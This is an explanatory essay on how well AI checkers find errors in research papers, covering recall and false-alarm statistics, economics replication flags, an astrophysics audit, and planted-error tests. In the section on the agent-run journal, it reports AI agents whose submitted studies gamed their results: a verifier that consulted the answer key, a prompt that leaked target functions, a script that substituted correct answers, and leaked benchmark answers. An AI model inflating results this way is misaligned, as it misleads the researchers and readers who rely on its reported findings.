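All of these results come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the main ChatGPT models between February and November 2024. ChatGPT could run Python, but the teams worked on studies in Stata or R, so people sometimes had to run its code on their own computers and report back. Current agents run the code themselves. Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex on only one paper, but both matched every published estimate in every run when they had the paper's original code. Reproducing results from working code is clearly no longer the obstacle it was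 for the AI-led teams.

### From 30% to 99% recall

Finding errors in published papers was still difficult for AI in 2025. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model tested scored above about 21%.

The clearest measurements of progress since then come from economics. Between January and April 2026, a project run by Olaf Willner and David Yanagizawa-Drott used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating government policies. They couldn't afford to have people review all of them, so they needed an automated checker and a way to test it. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), they present a codebook of the errors that such papers can contain, called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), and measure how often AI checkers detect known errors of these kinds.

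Early in 2025, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five in six. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI coding agent, found 99%. The lowest price at which a checker could find half of the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% applies to papers with one error each, and recall fell when a paper contained several. If the checker found each error independently, adding a second wouldn't change recall for either, so one error must make another harder to find. Perhaps the model concentrates on the most serious problem and stops looking. It makes sense to correct each error and run the checker again until it finds nothing new. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 18 configurations for this effect, compared with 80 in the main test, and the 18 didn't include all the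 newest models. The effect may be smaller in stronger models.

This weakness matters because agents' reports often contain more than one mistake. Many failed submissions in Lee and colleagues' benchmark had several kinds of fault at once.

Users also can't rely on a checker's confidence scores to decide which reports a person should read. If a checker is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the scores were too poorly calibrated for this purpose.

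The measured recall also depends on the codebook, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim covers every possible error. A mistake outside it doesn't affect the score. The same caution applies to a similar figure from medicine. Gomenyuk (2026), in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, reports that language models did better than people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, with Claude Opus 5.5 reaching 99%. That figure is hard to use without the false alarm rate, since flagging every study would also catch every error.

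Combining several checkers can raise recall, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that groups built largely from open-weight models were cost-effective. The gain is limited because checkers miss some of the same errors, and false alarms add up. If two checkers each wrongly flag 5% of the correct claims, independently, together they flag nearly 10%.

### What a flag is worth

The same checker can have very different precision on different reports. Let π be the share of claims that are wrong, R the checker's recall, and F its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct claims that it wrongly flags. Then

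$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose a report contains 200 claims, 10 of them wrong, and the checker has a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It will find nearly all 10 errors but also flag nine or ten of the 190 correct claims, so about half of its flags will be false. If only two of the 200 claims are wrong, the checker will raise about ten false alarms for two real errors, and precision will drop to 17%. As agents make fewer mistakes, a larger share of the flags will be false unless the checkers' false-alarm rate also falls.

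The value of an unflagged claim depends mainly on recall. The chance that such a claim is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{no flag})=\frac{\pi(1-R)}{\pi(1-R)+(1-\pi)(1-F)}$$

In the report with 10 wrong claims, any given claim has a 5% chance of being wrong before the check. If the checker's recall is 30%, a claim it doesn't flag still has a 3.7% chance of being wrong, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the claim is right. If recall is 99%, the chance falls to about 0.06%, which is a big improvement, provided the error is of a kind that the checker can detect.

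Researchers usually measure a checker's precision by asking experts whether the mistakes it flags are real. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers. Experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 83.2% of them (95% confidence interval about 79% to 87%). The checker ignored questions of judgement, such as whether a paper was novel or clearly written. This probably helped its precision, since reviewers can agree more easily on whether an equation is wrong than on whether a paper is novel. This kind of review doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed.

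Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also had an expert review flags from an older model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. The 99% recall belongs to Codex 5.6 Sol, so the two results describe different checkers. The newer model might have found more errors because it is more capable, or partly because it flags more readily, in which case its precision could be lower.

FabScore, the checker that compares papers with their code, showed this tradeoff. It was less precise on Codex than on Claude Code but seems to have found many more of the errors. Which version is better depends on how serious a missed error would be and how much time people have to review the flags.

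### Flags in 3,460 economics articles

A large number of flags can look like evidence of widespread error. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied a language model to 4,452 replication packages (the data and code that accompany published articles) from five leading economics journals. The model tried to reproduce each article's calculations and compared the results with the published ones. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

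This doesn't mean that 78% of the articles are wrong. An article counts as flagged if a single number in it or its appendix doesn't match, and economics articles contain a great many numbers. The 48 papers that Kohler and colleagues used had about 300 table values each. If every number had just a 0.5% chance of a mismatch, independently of the others, the share of articles with at least one would be

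$$1-0.995^{300}\approx 78\%$$

The finding is therefore compatible with an error rate of one number in 200. It is also compatible with the earlier study of 110 economics and political science articles, which found over 85% of claims computationally reproducible, because that percentage is based on claims, whereas this finding is based on articles.

The total of 3,460 also doesn't distinguish a mistyped digit in an appendix from a wrong main result, or show how often the workflow itself was at fault. Schwartz and colleagues treat reproduction partly as a test of whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, so some mismatches may come from misinterpreted code. They are still improving the workflow as they learn from individual cases, and the calculations for the appendices are less complete than those for the articles. For now, the flags are best treated as a list of places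 to look for errors. A checker could start with the flagged numbers that support each article's main claim, correct them, and see whether the conclusion changes.

The same study's workflow also tested how removing a small amount of data affected the results of 1,908 articles. In 963 of them, leaving out a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%, which is enough to double it or reverse its sign. An error in that unit's record could have a similarly large effect. But an estimate close to zero can easily change by more than 100%. If the clinic had reported b = 0.01 with a standard error of 0.20, leaving out any of several patients could change the estimate by that much without affecting the conclusion that there is no clear relationship.

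### Reading the paper or running the code

AI reviewers become more useful when they can run the code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies, most of them experiments on small language models, and reviewed one another's work.

Some of the journal's AI referees saw only the text of a submission. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An objection would therefore raise the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 52% (11/21) for a reader who didn't know which version the referee had seen.

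The repeated objections had some basis, since the corrected versions still had the limitation, though they now disclosed it. But someone checking claims needs to know whether a limitation was disclosed. "Physiotherapy predicts mobility in 60 patients, six of whom had incomplete records" may be a weak finding, but it isn't false. The text-only referees couldn't tell a weakness that an agent had disclosed from one it had hidden.

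A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that came with the studies. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). The "major" label alone was therefore not enough to tell whether a study's main finding would hold. The minor criticisms also deserved attention, since they made up almost a quarter of those that overturned a conclusion.

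These shares only approximate the referees' precision, because a criticism can be correct without overturning the main result, and a script can contain its own mistakes. Still, running a script replaces an opinion about whether a flaw matters with a calculation that others can inspect.

Reading the code without running it can reveal problems that are not apparent from the paper. When the referees were unavailable, the journal's agent editor read the code of three submissions and, within 15 minutes, found a serious mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each. In the first, a program for verifying answers looked them up in the answer key. In the second, a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After a warning from the editor, another agent checked its own submission and found that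 answers from the benchmark had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

This fits the earlier tests, in which AI checkers that only read an analysis missed many defects and accepted misattributed numbers. Newer models can do much better on papers with known errors, as CRED's 99% result shows, but some errors can't be found by reading the text.

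The agents were less reliable at interpreting the numbers. Their audits recomputed headline findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. But in 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, the agents treated non-significance as proof of no effect. The clinic's corrected result shows why this is wrong. With b = 0.231 and p = 0.25, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.63, so the data are compatible with no benefit, but also with a larger one than the agent originally reported. A checker has to check how a result is interpreted as well as recompute it.

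People will use AI reviewers anyway because they are cheap. The agents' journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite research finding that reproducing one study costs about $365 on average across ten leading economics journals. Reviewing a paper isn't equivalent to reproducing a study, but at four cents a review, nearly all of the cost is the human time needed to deal with the problems the reviewers flag.

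### The 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

An audit of astrophysics papers, announced in November 2026 and posted on Casey Handmer's website, used Claude Opus 5.5 and reported 872 major errors. The flags were published before specialists had reviewed them. The announcement said the team had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000.

*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of those papers went through only a shallow screening for signs such as plagiarism, retraction or chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 major errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, an average of 1.3 per paper. Of those 659 papers, 200 were chosen because they were the most cited.

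Durrett, a computer scientist, asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to examine a few of the claims. The first concerned a 2015 paper on how a galaxy's mass relates to its heavy-element content. According to the audit, the paper's simulations agreed with observations only because the comparison mixed different calibrations, the methods that convert measured light into chemical content. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error. The model's proposed correction relied heavily on a single calibration, which specialists generally avoid because individual calibrations are uncertain. Torrey has co-written research critical of the paper's claim, so there is no obvious reason to suspect him of bias in its favour.

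Durrett concludes that many of the supposed human errors are the AI's own. The examples show that the list contains false alarms, but not how many, because Torrey looked at familiar papers rather than a random sample. The examples also present only the critics' side of the dispute. Estimating what share of the 872 flags are correct would require specialists to judge a random sample of them. With a sample of 50, the margin of error would be at most about 14 percentage points either way, which is enough to distinguish a mostly sound list from a mostly false one.

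The disputed flag is also hard to judge, because whether a comparison between simulations and telescopes is fair depends on which methods astronomers trust and why, and much of that knowledge may not be in the paper. By contrast, a script can check whether a coefficient matches its output file. A checker that is precise about numbers may therefore be much less precise about scientific judgement, and an audit that counts both kinds of flag in one total makes this difference hard to see.

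False alarms also burden people other than the auditor. At one hour per flag, a specialist would need almost 22 working weeks to review all 872 flags. Researchers whose sound work is flagged have to defend it against a public accusation.

### Would an AI checker notice a record swap?

Some of the known errors in the 2024 team experiment resemble the record errors that distort correlations. They included incorrect merges, wrongly defined variables and uncleaned variables. An incorrect merge can mismatch records, as a swap does, and a wrongly defined variable can reverse a scale.

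The AI-led teams did less badly on errors in data preparation than on errors in the regression analysis. The human-only teams found more errors of both kinds, but the difference was statistically significant only for the regression analysis (p = 0.007), not for data preparation (p = 0.165). With only about 35 teams in each group, the non-significant result doesn't show that ChatGPT was as good as people at finding faulty merges. Both comparisons were also exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not planned them as main tests.

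All of these errors are in the code, where a careful reader can find them. Records swapped by a clerk are harder to detect because the code is correct. A text-only checker has almost no chance of finding the swap, and even a checker with the data may need a second source, such as the paper forms. A high score on a benchmark of errors in papers is therefore weak evidence that a checker can find swapped records.

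Users can test this themselves by planting mix-ups in clean data, as MixupMapper's developers did with genetic samples. The clinic could take 40 different groups of patients whose records it has verified, swap two patients' scores in each of 20 groups, and leave the other 20 groups unchanged. Some swaps should strengthen the correlation and others weaken it, because the two kinds are not equally easy to detect. The checker should receive the independent source with each table, but no hint about which tables contain a swap.

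If the checker finds all k of k planted errors, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its recall is

$$R_{\min}=0.05^{1/k}$$

If the checker finds all 20 planted swaps, the lower limit on its recall is 86%. To support a claim of at least 99% recall, it would have to find about 300 planted swaps without a miss. The 20 untouched tables measure false alarms in the same way. If the checker reports no swaps in them, its false-alarm rate is probably below 14%. A checker that reports a swap in all 40 tables finds every planted swap but is useless, because it also flags every untouched table.
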